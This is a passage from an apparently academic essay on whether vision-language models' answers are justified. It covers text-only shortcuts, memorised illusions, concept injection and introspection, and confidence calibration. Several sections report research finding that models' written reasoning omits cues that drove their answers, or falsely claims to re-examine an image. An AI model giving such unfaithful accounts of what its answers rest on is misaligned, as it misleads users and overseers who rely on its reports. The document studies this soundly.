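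They then removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture, which left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, GPT-5.1 still got 67.1% right with the pictures, so it must have been using them. On the remaining MicroVQA questions it got 15.4%, which is below chance. This filter also removes easy questions and keeps those where the text is misleading, so these figures don't measure vision alone. Still, the two scores differ so much that a single figure for GPT-5.1's reliability on questions about pictures would be of little use.

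*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains why training allows a model to ignore the picture. A model that does so loses only the information that the picture adds to the question. If 99 of 100 bananas in the training pictures are yellow, the picture adds on average about 0.08 bits to a question about a banana's colour, compared with 1 bit if half of them were blue. The training data also never include a question whose picture is missing, so a model can learn to assume a typical picture when there is none without being penalised. In tests on ten domains, having the picture raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points.

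Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it outperformed every frontier model they tried, and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model is rather like Norman, since it answers reliably about lungs it has no ordinary way of seeing. But its reliability comes from patterns in the benchmark's questions and would probably disappear if a doctor asked her own question. A reliabilist can therefore say that the relevant process is answering questions about patients, and that the model isn't reliable at this.

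### Pictures that differ from the famous version

Sun and colleagues altered pictures of 27 classic illusions in ways that models might not expect. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, for example, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them, so they made the two central circles actually differ in size. They also made control pictures without the parts that cause the illusion. A model scored only if it answered both of two opposite questions correctly.

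| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-5 detected the change about half the time in the control pictures but almost never when the familiar illusion surrounded it. This is good evidence that it recalled the textbook answer, because poor vision should have affected both kinds of picture. Qwen2.5-VL-3B also did badly on the altered controls, so poor vision may well explain its failures.

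Sun and colleagues divide each model's drop in accuracy on the illusions by its drop on the controls. They interpret GPT-5's ratio of 1.97 (87.3/44.3) as memory overriding vision, and Claude Opus 4.1's ratio of about 1 as competition between the two. But a model that judged everything to be "the same" would also have a ratio of 1 without any such competition, because its accuracy would drop from 100% to 0% on both kinds of picture.

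They also told GPT-5 to ignore its prior knowledge and compare carefully. Its accuracy on size illusions rose by 64 points for altered pictures but fell by 84 points for the originals. They take the rise as a sign that memory had suppressed the model's visual ability. However, the model might have switched from usually answering "the same" to usually answering "different", which would produce the same pattern.

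GPT-5 is reliable about the illusions people usually post but not about the altered ones, so its reliability depends on which pictures we count. Reliabilism faces a similar problem in a thought experiment where a demon gives people false experiences exactly like our true ones. The victims' way of forming beliefs is unreliable in their world but reliable in ours, and many philosophers think their beliefs are as justified as ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Comesaña's suggestion that "justified" has two readings, one for each world. GPT-5's errors are harder to excuse than the victims' because the altered picture shows the difference in size, while nothing in the victims' experience reveals the deception.

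### Telling a good answer from a bad one

Someone who wants to know whether to trust a particular answer might look at an attention map, which shows which patches the model attended to. It's natural to think that an answer is more trustworthy if the attention is concentrated on one place. Mann and colleagues tested this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They measured how spread out the attention was by its entropy,

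H = −Σ m log m

where m is each patch's share of the attention. If one of four patches gets all of it, H is 0, and if all four get equal shares, H is log 4, or about 1.39.

Across 3,090 questions, the correlation between H and correctness was −0.012. The number of separate places the model attended to didn't predict correctness either. Hiding the most attended 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma, so attention still affected the answers. A more complex classifier that used attention from all 32 layers of LLaVA reached an AUC of 0.725, so attention contains some information about correctness, though a person couldn't easily see it on an attention map. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) reports the same accuracy figures from the same method and models, so it isn't independent confirmation.

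Linear probes did much better. On POPE, a probe on the activations predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.971 for Qwen2-VL and 0.738 for PaliGemma. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was barely better than chance, at 0.53 to 0.55. But the probes may be detecting the object rather than reliability. If a model always answers "yes", its answer is correct exactly when the object is there, so a probe for correctness is a probe for the object. To the extent that LLaVA has this bias, its result may be a larger version of the lamp finding, in which the activations contain information about the object that is missing from the answer. The probe may also rely on information the model doesn't use to answer. When Mann and colleagues disabled the five neurons that mattered most to LLaVA's probe, the model lost a net four correct answers out of 200.

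They also sampled ten answers to each question. When all ten agreed, the answer was right 90.8% of the time. A user could treat unanimous answers as if they came from a separate, more reliable process, although the same model produces all the answers.

### Whether a mixed answer is perceptual

Most of these answers depend on both the picture and background knowledge, so few would count as justified perceptual beliefs if such beliefs had to come from the senses alone. Helton and Nanay (2023) argue in *Against the Very Idea of a Perceptual Belief* that human beliefs don't meet this standard either. When we see a cat behind a picket fence, our visual system fills in the hidden parts in a way that depends on what we know about cats. They conclude that we can't cleanly separate perceptual beliefs from other beliefs, though some are more perceptual than others.

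They also reject the view, which they attribute to Lyons, that a perceptual belief is simply an output of the perceptual system. If your eyes are closed and someone tells you that there is an apple on the desk, you may form your belief by picturing the apple. This uses the perceptual system, but the belief comes from what you were told. A model that describes a missing X-ray is a more extreme case, because it has no image tokens and so no visual state in the sense used here.

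On this view, an answer can depend partly on the language prior and still be perceptual to some degree, which can be roughly measured by how much the answer would change with a different picture. LLaVA's constant "yes" wouldn't change at all, so it isn't perceptual. The role of the background knowledge also matters. With the cat, it fills in what the fence hides, but when a VLM answers "yellow" about a blue banana, the prior contradicts something the picture shows. Helton and Nanay's argument supports using knowledge to fill gaps, but not to contradict the picture.

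### What a user can rely on

A user may not care whether an answer is perceptual, or whether the model has any reason for it. Juan Durán's computational reliabilism supports this attitude. As Oh (2024) summarises it in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, people can be justified in believing the results of an opaque computer program if they have good indicators of its reliability. These include sound design and maintenance, the use of established scientific theory and expert assessment, and acceptance by the relevant scientific communities. Oh discusses predictive models in science and explicitly excludes generative ones, so applying the view to VLMs extends it.

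A user who knew the lamp results could reasonably believe LLaVA when it chooses between two named objects and ignore it when it answers "yes". But she would need figures for the kind of question she is asking, from tests in conditions like hers. If her picture fails to upload, the model may describe it anyway, and figures from tests with pictures won't apply.

High benchmark accuracy can therefore be a poor indicator of reliability, even when it is measured correctly. A hospital that knew only that the text-only model had beaten radiologists on a held-out test might reasonably begin to trust it. If the hospital then learned that the model never receives the X-rays, the score would no longer be a good reason to expect correct answers about its own patients. So even a user who cares only about reliability has some reason to find out what the answers are based on.

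## Whether the model can tell and say what its answer rests on

A simple way to find out what an answer rests on is to ask whoever gave it. A driver who says there is enough fuel can explain that she has just read the gauge, and a passenger who says the same can admit, if he is honest, that he was hoping not to stop. Asking a VLM is less dependable, since some models describe X-rays that nobody has supplied. According to several theories of justification, a subject that can't tell what its answer rests on may lack justification for that answer, even if its answers are reliable.

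### What some theories require besides reliability

Access internalism holds that whatever justifies a belief must be something the believer can become aware of by reflection. Norman, BonJour's reliable clairvoyant, shows why this is attractive. From his own point of view, his belief about the President is no better than a hunch. If he asked himself why he held it, he would find no reason, whereas the driver would find one in how the gauge looked.

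Michael Bergmann has argued that the requirement is either impossible to meet or pointless. If the driver must be aware of the gauge reading and also believe that it supports her belief about the tank, this further belief needs justification too. She must then be aware of something that supports it and believe that it does so, and so on without end. If she only has to be aware of the reading, then Norman could meet the requirement by feeling a tingle in his hand whenever his clairvoyance works. But he seems no better off with the tingle unless he has some idea of what it means. An access internalist could reply that a tingle isn't about the President, whereas the way the gauge looks is about the gauge. If so, the weaker requirement still has a point for states with content. A VLM also has a better chance of meeting the weaker requirement than the stronger one.

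Sellars more specifically required that a person know her own colour reports to be reliable. This looks circular, because she could apparently learn that only from past observations, which would have required the same knowledge. Sellars replied that she can now remember earlier occasions on which something was green and she called it green, even if she didn't count as knowing it was green at the time. A VLM's training text may well include statements about how often such models get colours wrong, so the model could output a fair estimate of its own reliability. But a VLM usually keeps no record of its earlier answers or of which were right, so it lacks the evidence Sellars had in mind.

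James Pryor and Michael Huemer ask for much less reflection. Pryor argued in 2000 that if it perceptually seems to someone that there is a hand in front of her, she thereby has some justification for believing it, as long as she has no defeater. Huemer extended the idea to other appearances, such as those of memory. On both views, a person needn't know that her eyes are reliable or think about her experience, so a small child can have justified perceptual beliefs. Both philosophers take the seeming that justifies a belief to be a conscious state. Pryor holds that a visual experience can justify a belief because of the way it presents something as being so.

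Blindsight is the hard case for all these views. In the 1970s, Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues studied a patient, D.B., who had lost part of his visual cortex in an operation and said he saw nothing in most of the left half of his visual field. When they made him guess whether a line shown there was horizontal or vertical, he was right far more often than chance, and his success surprised him.

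Because D.B. only guessed, philosophers often discuss Ned Block's imaginary patient, who has learned to guess without prompting. The thought that the line is vertical simply comes to him, and it is usually true. A reliabilist has reason to call his belief justified. On Pryor's view he has no perceptual justification, because nothing looks vertical to him. For an access internalist, it matters whether he has learned his own success rate. If he has, he can reason that his hunches are usually right, but then he relies on his record, much as someone relies on a thermometer. Ian Phillips has argued that real patients have weak conscious vision and are reluctant to call it seeing. If he is right, we know less about unconscious perception from actual cases than most of this discussion assumes.

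An unconscious VLM with accurate visual states would be much like Block's patient. On Pryor's and Huemer's view, whether a visual state can justify an answer for the model depends on whether the model is conscious. The experiments described below don't settle whether it is, because they measure what models report and what changes those reports. They are better tests of the weaker access requirement, which a model could hardly meet if its reports about its own states were no more accurate than guesses.

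### Telling a thought from a visible object

Psychologists use the term reality monitoring for the ability to tell, for example, whether you locked the door or only thought about locking it. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, tested six VLMs for this ability. They added a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it had seen the object or received an injected thought.

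To get a direction for "pizza", they recorded the activation at the end of the prompt "Tell me about pizza", subtracted the average for 50 unrelated words, and scaled the result to a length of one. They then changed each chosen activation h at one layer to

h + α · ‖h‖ · v

where v is the direction and ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so with α = 0.2 and v = (1, 0) the new activation is (4, 4). Scaling by the length keeps injections at different layers comparable. For a "thought", they added v only at the positions that open the model's reply and at each word it then wrote, which left the positions of the picture and the question as they were.

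The model was told that a researcher might inject a thought, and that this thought would be separate from the image. It then had to fill in three fields: the main visible object, "yes" or "no" to whether a thought had been injected, and one word for the thought. A report counted as clean if the model answered "yes", named the concept as the thought, and didn't also name it as the visible object. The image was usually a plain grey square. Of the 150 concepts, 50 were used to choose the best layer and injection strength for each model.

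Gemma-3-27B gave a clean report in 34.7% of trials with the injection at layer 37 of 62 and α = 0.2. The rate was 33.0% on the 100 concepts not used to choose these settings. Without an injection, it reported a thought in only 3 of 972 trials. Random directions of the same strength never led it to report one, and injections never changed a correct "no" to "yes" on 100 unrelated factual questions, so a general push towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

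An injection might also just make the word "pizza" more likely in any reply. As a check, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked for the first word that came to mind and didn't mention thoughts being injected. These are the main results in per cent, where exact naming requires the concept's own word:

| Model | "Yes" after injection | Clean report | Exact naming as a thought | Exact naming as first word | Concept reported as seen | Clean report, other object in view |
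|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7 | 34.7 | 31.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 28.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 10.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 21.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.3 | 4.7 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 8.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 | – | 48.7 | 16.0 |

LLaVA didn't follow the first-word prompt, and the other four smaller or sparser models named the concept less often when asked about thoughts, so only Gemma's reports are evidence of anything beyond ordinary steering. Gemma's margin depends somewhat on the scoring, since a looser match that accepts "loyalty" for "dog" gives 34.7% against 15.3%. The researchers also chose the layer and strength that gave the best thought reports, which favours that side of the comparison. The difference is still too large to dismiss.

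### The right content from the wrong source

Gemma is much worse at identifying where a concept came from. In 22.7% of the trials with a grey square, it listed the injected concept as the visible object. This error became more common as the injection got stronger, rising from 0% of trials at half the strength to 51% at double the strength.

The prompt mattered just as much. Without the sentence saying that thoughts are separate from the image, clean reports fell to 10.0%, and reports of the concept as visible rose to 65%. When the "yes" or "no" came before the visible object, there were no clean reports. Under another wording, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of ordinary pictures when nothing had been injected, giving "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. These pictures may have activated such associations, in which case the model correctly named something in its own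 activations but was wrong about how it got there.

With an unrelated object in view, clean reports fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. "Yes" reports also fell, from 44.7% to 15.3%, so the failure was not only in naming. Real photographs had the same effect. But when the injection was at layer 33, clean reports were rare anyway (8.0%), and a visible object didn't reduce them. LLaVA's figure rose with an object in view. One possible reason is that the real object already occupied the first field, so the injected concept could go only into the third. A model could then produce a clean report without distinguishing the two sources.

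These mistakes matter for justification because whether the same content supports a claim can depend on its source. A juror may clearly remember that the defendant owned a knife but not whether a witness said so or she read it in a newspaper. Her memory is accurate, but she doesn't know how much weight to give it, or whether to change her belief if the judge tells her to disregard the witness. Likewise, a state with the content "pizza" supports "there is a pizza in the picture" if it comes from the picture, but not if it comes from an injected thought. When Gemma lists a pizza as visible in a grey square, it correctly names a concept in its activations but mistakes that concept for visual evidence.

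The researchers also injected concepts on the visual side, using directions derived from pictures instead of words. When they did this at the image tokens of layer 5, Gemma listed the concept as visible in 62% of trials and never reported an injected thought. With injections inside the vision encoder, it listed the concept in up to 43% of trials, again without reporting a thought. It's less clear that these are mistakes about source. The model gets its information about the picture from the image tokens, so if someone alters them, an answer that cites the picture correctly identifies the route the information took, even though it is wrong about what the picture shows. A person with a vivid hallucination makes the same error, and most access internalists would allow that her experience still gives her a reason for her belief.

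Random directions at the image tokens led Gemma to report a thought in up to 46% of trials. The study contrasts this with coherent concepts, which the model treats as things it sees. Part of the contrast may come from strength, because the 46% rate required a strength of 0.8, while 0.2 was enough for the model to treat a concept as visible at the same layer.

### Where the reports go wrong

A missing report can mean that the concept has left no usable trace, or that something later blocks the report. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried to find out which was the case in Gemma. Using half of the concepts, they calculated a direction at layer 45 as the average difference between trials in which the model leaned towards "yes" and trials in which it leaned towards "no". They then added this direction in trials with the other half of the concepts. Under the prompt that had produced no clean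 reports, "yes" reports rose to 80% and clean ones to 38.7%. The direction contained no information about the concepts in these trials, so that information must already have been in the activations.

The same direction helped much less under other prompts. Under the standard prompt, it caused false reports in 83% of trials without an injection. Under a third prompt, it raised "yes" reports to 39%, but clean reports reached only 2.7%, and the model still listed the concept as visible in 49% of trials. Here the model had apparently already treated the concept as part of the picture, and pushing its answer towards "yes" didn't undo this.

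To find where a visible object interferes, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replaced the photograph's image tokens with those of the grey square from a given layer onwards. Starting at layer 5 or 15 brought clean reports back to about 33%. Starting at layer 25 or later didn't help, and the model listed the injected concept as visible in 69% to 77% of trials. By layer 25, the text positions had evidently taken in whatever suppresses the report. The researchers suggest that the early layers register that some object is present and the injected concept then supplies its identity, though they note that they didn't measure this directly.

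Gemma's reports about its own answers seem to rest on the picture too. The researchers showed it an object, wrote either the object's name or an unrelated word into its reply, and asked whether it had intended that answer. It accepted the right name in 97% of trials and rejected the unrelated word in 99%. When they injected the unrelated concept beforehand, Gemma accepted the word in at most 1.3% of trials, whereas similar injections in earlier work had changed text-only models' answers to such questions. Gemma probably infers what it "meant" by comparing the word with the picture, rather than by accessing the state that produced the answer. People often do something similar.

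The confusion of sources also affects ordinary descriptions. Across 108 photographs, no caption mentioned a chosen absent object before the injection, but 87% did after an injection at the image tokens. When models were asked whether the object was in the picture, "yes" answers rose only from 7% to between 12% and 19%, and injecting unrelated directions had about the same effect. A yes/no test would therefore miss most of these errors. Injections are artificial, and the experiment doesn't show that uninjected models hallucinate objects in this way. The concepts were all concrete nouns, and the layer results come from Gemma alone.

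### Influences that the written reasoning leaves out

Many VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, and users may take this as an account of what the answer rests on. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, checked whether the reasoning of twelve VLMs mentions misleading cues. For each of 100 questions about which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera, they made one version in which a cue favoured the right answer and one in which it favoured the wrong one. Some cues were in the text, such as a hint or an asterisk. Others were in the picture, such as a thicker box around one object or swapped left and right positions.

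They then looked only at pairs where the model's answer had followed the cue, and had GPT-4.1 classify whether the reasoning relied on the cue, mentioned it but set it aside, or never mentioned it. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason (QVQ-72B, o4-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.5) often acknowledged cues in the text but acknowledged cues in the picture less often, and they hardly ever mentioned box thickness or left-right position. The other models almost never acknowledged any cue. Some reasoning contradicted its own conclusion. In one example, the model gave good reasons but didn't base its answer on them. It described a refrigerator as smaller and more distant than a door, then concluded that the refrigerator was closer.

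Balasubramanian and colleagues also used two collections of photographs with natural cues. In one, the model had to say whether a celebrity was blond, and blond hair is more common among the women. In the other, it had to classify birds as water or land birds, and the background could be misleading. The last column for each task gives the share of reasoning that admits relying on the cue:

| Model | Hair: cue misleads | Hair: cue helps | Hair: admits | Birds: cue misleads | Birds: cue helps | Birds: admits |
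|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88% | 91% | 0% | 64% | 96% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 82% | 92% | 0% | 75% | 98% | 88% |
| Llama-3.2V-11B | 88% | 94% | 0% | 49% | 97% | 41% |
| QVQ-72B | 85% | 93% | 1% | 62% | 96% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 92% | 0% | 90% | 97% | 70% |

Across all twelve models, between 41% and 94% of the reasoning about birds mentioned relying on the background, but at most 1% of the reasoning about hair mentioned relying on gender. The hair result is weaker than it looks, because gender seems to have changed only a few answers in each hundred, so accurate reasoning would seldom have needed to mention it. Even those changes may not be due to gender, since the photographs of women and men were different and the blond men may have had darker hair. But these problems can't explain the whole contrast. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the misleading cue lowered the score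 by 5 points with hair and 7 with birds, yet the reasoning mentioned relying on the cue 0% of the time with hair and 70% with birds. Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. If so, the reasoning serves more to justify the answer than to report what caused it.

Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Heart Means Recursion*, found that pictures can influence a model's choices in ways that would be hard to defend. They added pictures of simple coloured symbols to a programming task with two equally good solutions, one recursive (a function that calls itself) and one iterative (a loop). Without a picture, Claude Opus 4.7 never chose recursion, and with a red heart it always did. For symbols that shifted Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices, the model dismissed the symbol as irrelevant in 71.5% of its written reasoning.

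This last figure should be heavily discounted. A symbol counted as having an effect if it changed the share of recursive solutions by at least 10 percentage points, or 2 runs in 20. Gemini's normal share was 40%, and at that rate a symbol with no effect would pass the test about half the time. Even a symbol with a real average effect may not have changed every solution. GPT-5.4 is a better case because it never chose recursion without a picture. Its reasoning credited the symbol 50.4% of the time when the symbol had an effect and 74.7% of the time when it had none, so treating that credit as evidence of the symbol's influence would have been worse than ignoring it.

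### Claims to look again

VLMs often write sentences like "let me check the figure again". In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models then look at the picture again. A model first reasoned about one picture. The researchers then added such a sentence to its reasoning, replaced the picture with a very similar one that has a different correct answer, and let the model continue. They tested 15 models on 800 pairs of pictures, mostly from mathematics problems. If a model looked again, it should do about as well as when it sees only the new picture.

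None did. The drop ranged from about 18 to 60 percentage points, and in most families it was much larger for the "Thinking" versions, which write long reasoning. In a further test, the request to look again came from the user in a separate message:

| Model | New picture only | Swapped, model's own "let me check" | Swapped, user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
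| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The Thinking versions did about as badly (35.2% and 35.3%) when Shi and colleagues made the swap at points where the model itself had written something similar to the inserted sentence. This suggests that they didn't fail just because the sentence was foreign to the model. The user's request worked with the same long reasoning still in place, so the length of that reasoning alone can't have prevented the larger model from using the new picture.

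Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to low attention to the image tokens. In one layer of the large Thinking model, their attention score rose by 1.07, to 2.41, after the model's own sentence and by 2.21, to 2.85, after the user's request. The second rise was larger partly because it started from a lower point. Two layers later the scores were practically equal (1.20 and 1.21), but accuracy was 34.1% after the model's own sentence and 85.4% after the user's request. The amount of attention is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. It does play some part, since doubling the attention weights on image tokens raised the smaller Thinking model's accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%.

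If the image has not been swapped, a model may do quite well by relying on what it has already written about it. The answer then rests on the image indirectly, through that text. But if the model writes that it is checking the image again and does not do so, it has added no new evidence, and a user who reads the claim may become more confident for no reason.

People do this too. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most participants didn't notice and went on to explain a choice they hadn't made. An access internalist can still hold that they had justified beliefs about the faces, because the requirement concerns what a person can become aware of by reflecting carefully, and people often explain themselves without careful reflection. One could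 defend a VLM in the same way if it answers correctly once the user asks it to look.

### Representations ready to be put into words

A model could meet the weaker access requirement without ever describing its states, as long as it could do so if asked. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such states in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the Jacobian lens, which gives each vocabulary entry a direction at each layer. An activation's J-space component is the closest match to it that can be built from a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

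In one test, the model had to think of a sport and then name it. The lens ranked "Soccer" highly just before the answer, and exchanging the soccer direction for the rugby direction made the model answer "Rugby". Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this is not very surprising, since the directions were chosen for their effect on words. A better test used concept vectors made in the same way as those for Gemma. On average, only 6% to 7% of each vector's variance lay in the J-space. Exchanging this part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for exchanging the much larger remainder at equal strength. When the researchers also prevented the remainder from re-entering the J-space in later layers, its effect fell to zero.

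The contents of the J-space depend on the question. In one example, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked only to supply that word, it did so correctly, but "adjective" didn't appear in the lens readings. When asked to name the word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared while it was reading the passage. So a model can use information that isn't available for report and make it available when a task requires it. This seems to fit access internalism well, since access internalists ask what someone *can* become aware of.

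This may not be enough, though. The model processed the passage again for the second question, so its success doesn't show that it could have reported what its earlier answer depended on. A model might also be able to report "blue" without being able to report it as something it saw. Gemma could name "pizza" and still be wrong about where it came from. And the lens detects only what single vocabulary entries stand for, so it misses the exact shape of a squiggle or a shade like red27. If such detail never becomes reportable, an access internalist would have to deny that it can justify an answer, even when the answer depends on it.

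She might soften this by allowing "it looks like that" as a report, as McDowell allowed "that shade" as a concept. A VLM could perhaps do the same by marking a place in the picture. But the mark would have to depend on the detail that led to the answer, and researchers would need to test this by changing that detail.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues suggest a test that goes beyond naming, based on tasks in which a person must use information to *avoid* a response. When researchers asked a blindsight patient to name a place where a stimulus hadn't appeared, he tended to name the place where it had. Following the commentary's suggestion, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a passage that implied France without naming it, and asked for a different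 country. When they removed the direction for "France" in the early J-space layers, Claude could still name France when asked, but it failed to avoid the name about five times as often. The J-space therefore seems to matter for controlling an answer as well as for producing it.

Dehaene and Naccache think that being conscious of information is nothing more than having it enter a workspace of this sort in the brain, and they see many of the same ingredients in Claude. If they are right about both, the gap between access and conscious appearance would be much smaller than Pryor's view suggests. In the same set of commentaries, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors distinguish access from conscious appearance. They call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness so far from research on the internals of language models, but they remain very uncertain whether the models have any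 experience.

### Confidence as a witness's report

A model can also state how sure it is. Researchers usually judge such statements by calibration, which means that answers given with 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time. *Uncertainty as Perceptual Testimony in Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that this is a category error, because calibration suits measurements, such as the probability a model assigns to a word, while a statement like "I'm 95% sure" is testimony. On this view, the authority of a VLM's testimony depends, like a witness's, on what it saw.

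We expect a good witness to have reasons that fit her confidence and to respond to reasons to doubt her claim. If she says a car was blue, she should become less sure on learning that the street lamps gave off blue light, but not because a lawyer raises his voice. The paper adds that a VLM's outputs about a picture should also cohere with the picture. It illustrates these norms by testing Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 images with visual noise, covered parts, challenges in the text, and pressure without argument. Claude gave specific visual reasons, but its stated confidence stayed near the maximum when the images were mildly degraded, even though the evidence it cited had become weaker.

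This is a small illustration with a single model, and high confidence can still be justified when a picture gets slightly worse, since a dog behind light noise may be just as easy to recognise. To know whether the confidence should have fallen, we need to know whether accuracy fell, which is a question of calibration.

Calibration can tell users how far to rely on an answer, even if we haven't decided whether the model is capable of testimony. If we do treat its answers as testimony, its record still matters, because we judge human witnesses and weather forecasters partly by their records. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, in *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, study the calibration of the confidence that VLMs express in words. Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, report that larger VLMs are consistently better at representing their own uncertainty. Wang and Nalisnick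 (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, found that telling models to abstain when unsure made them much more reliable on everyday photographs, but not on specialised tasks like classifying galaxies.

A single overall calibration figure can hide the failure that the testimony paper describes. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model's confidence is always 90%, and that it is right about 99 of 100 clear pictures and 81 of 100 noisy ones. It is right about 180 of 200, so it is perfectly calibrated overall, even though its confidence doesn't change with the noise. A defender of calibration can answer that we should measure clear and noisy pictures separately, which would show an error of 9 points on each.

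A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated even when the model misreports what its answer rests on. Suppose a model identifies a dog, cites its floppy ears, and states 95% confidence. Someone then covers the ears, and both confidence and accuracy stay at 95% because the answer depended on the tail. A user who knows that floppy ears are a poor guide to this breed would wrongly distrust the answer, and one who knows that the tail is misleading would have no warning.
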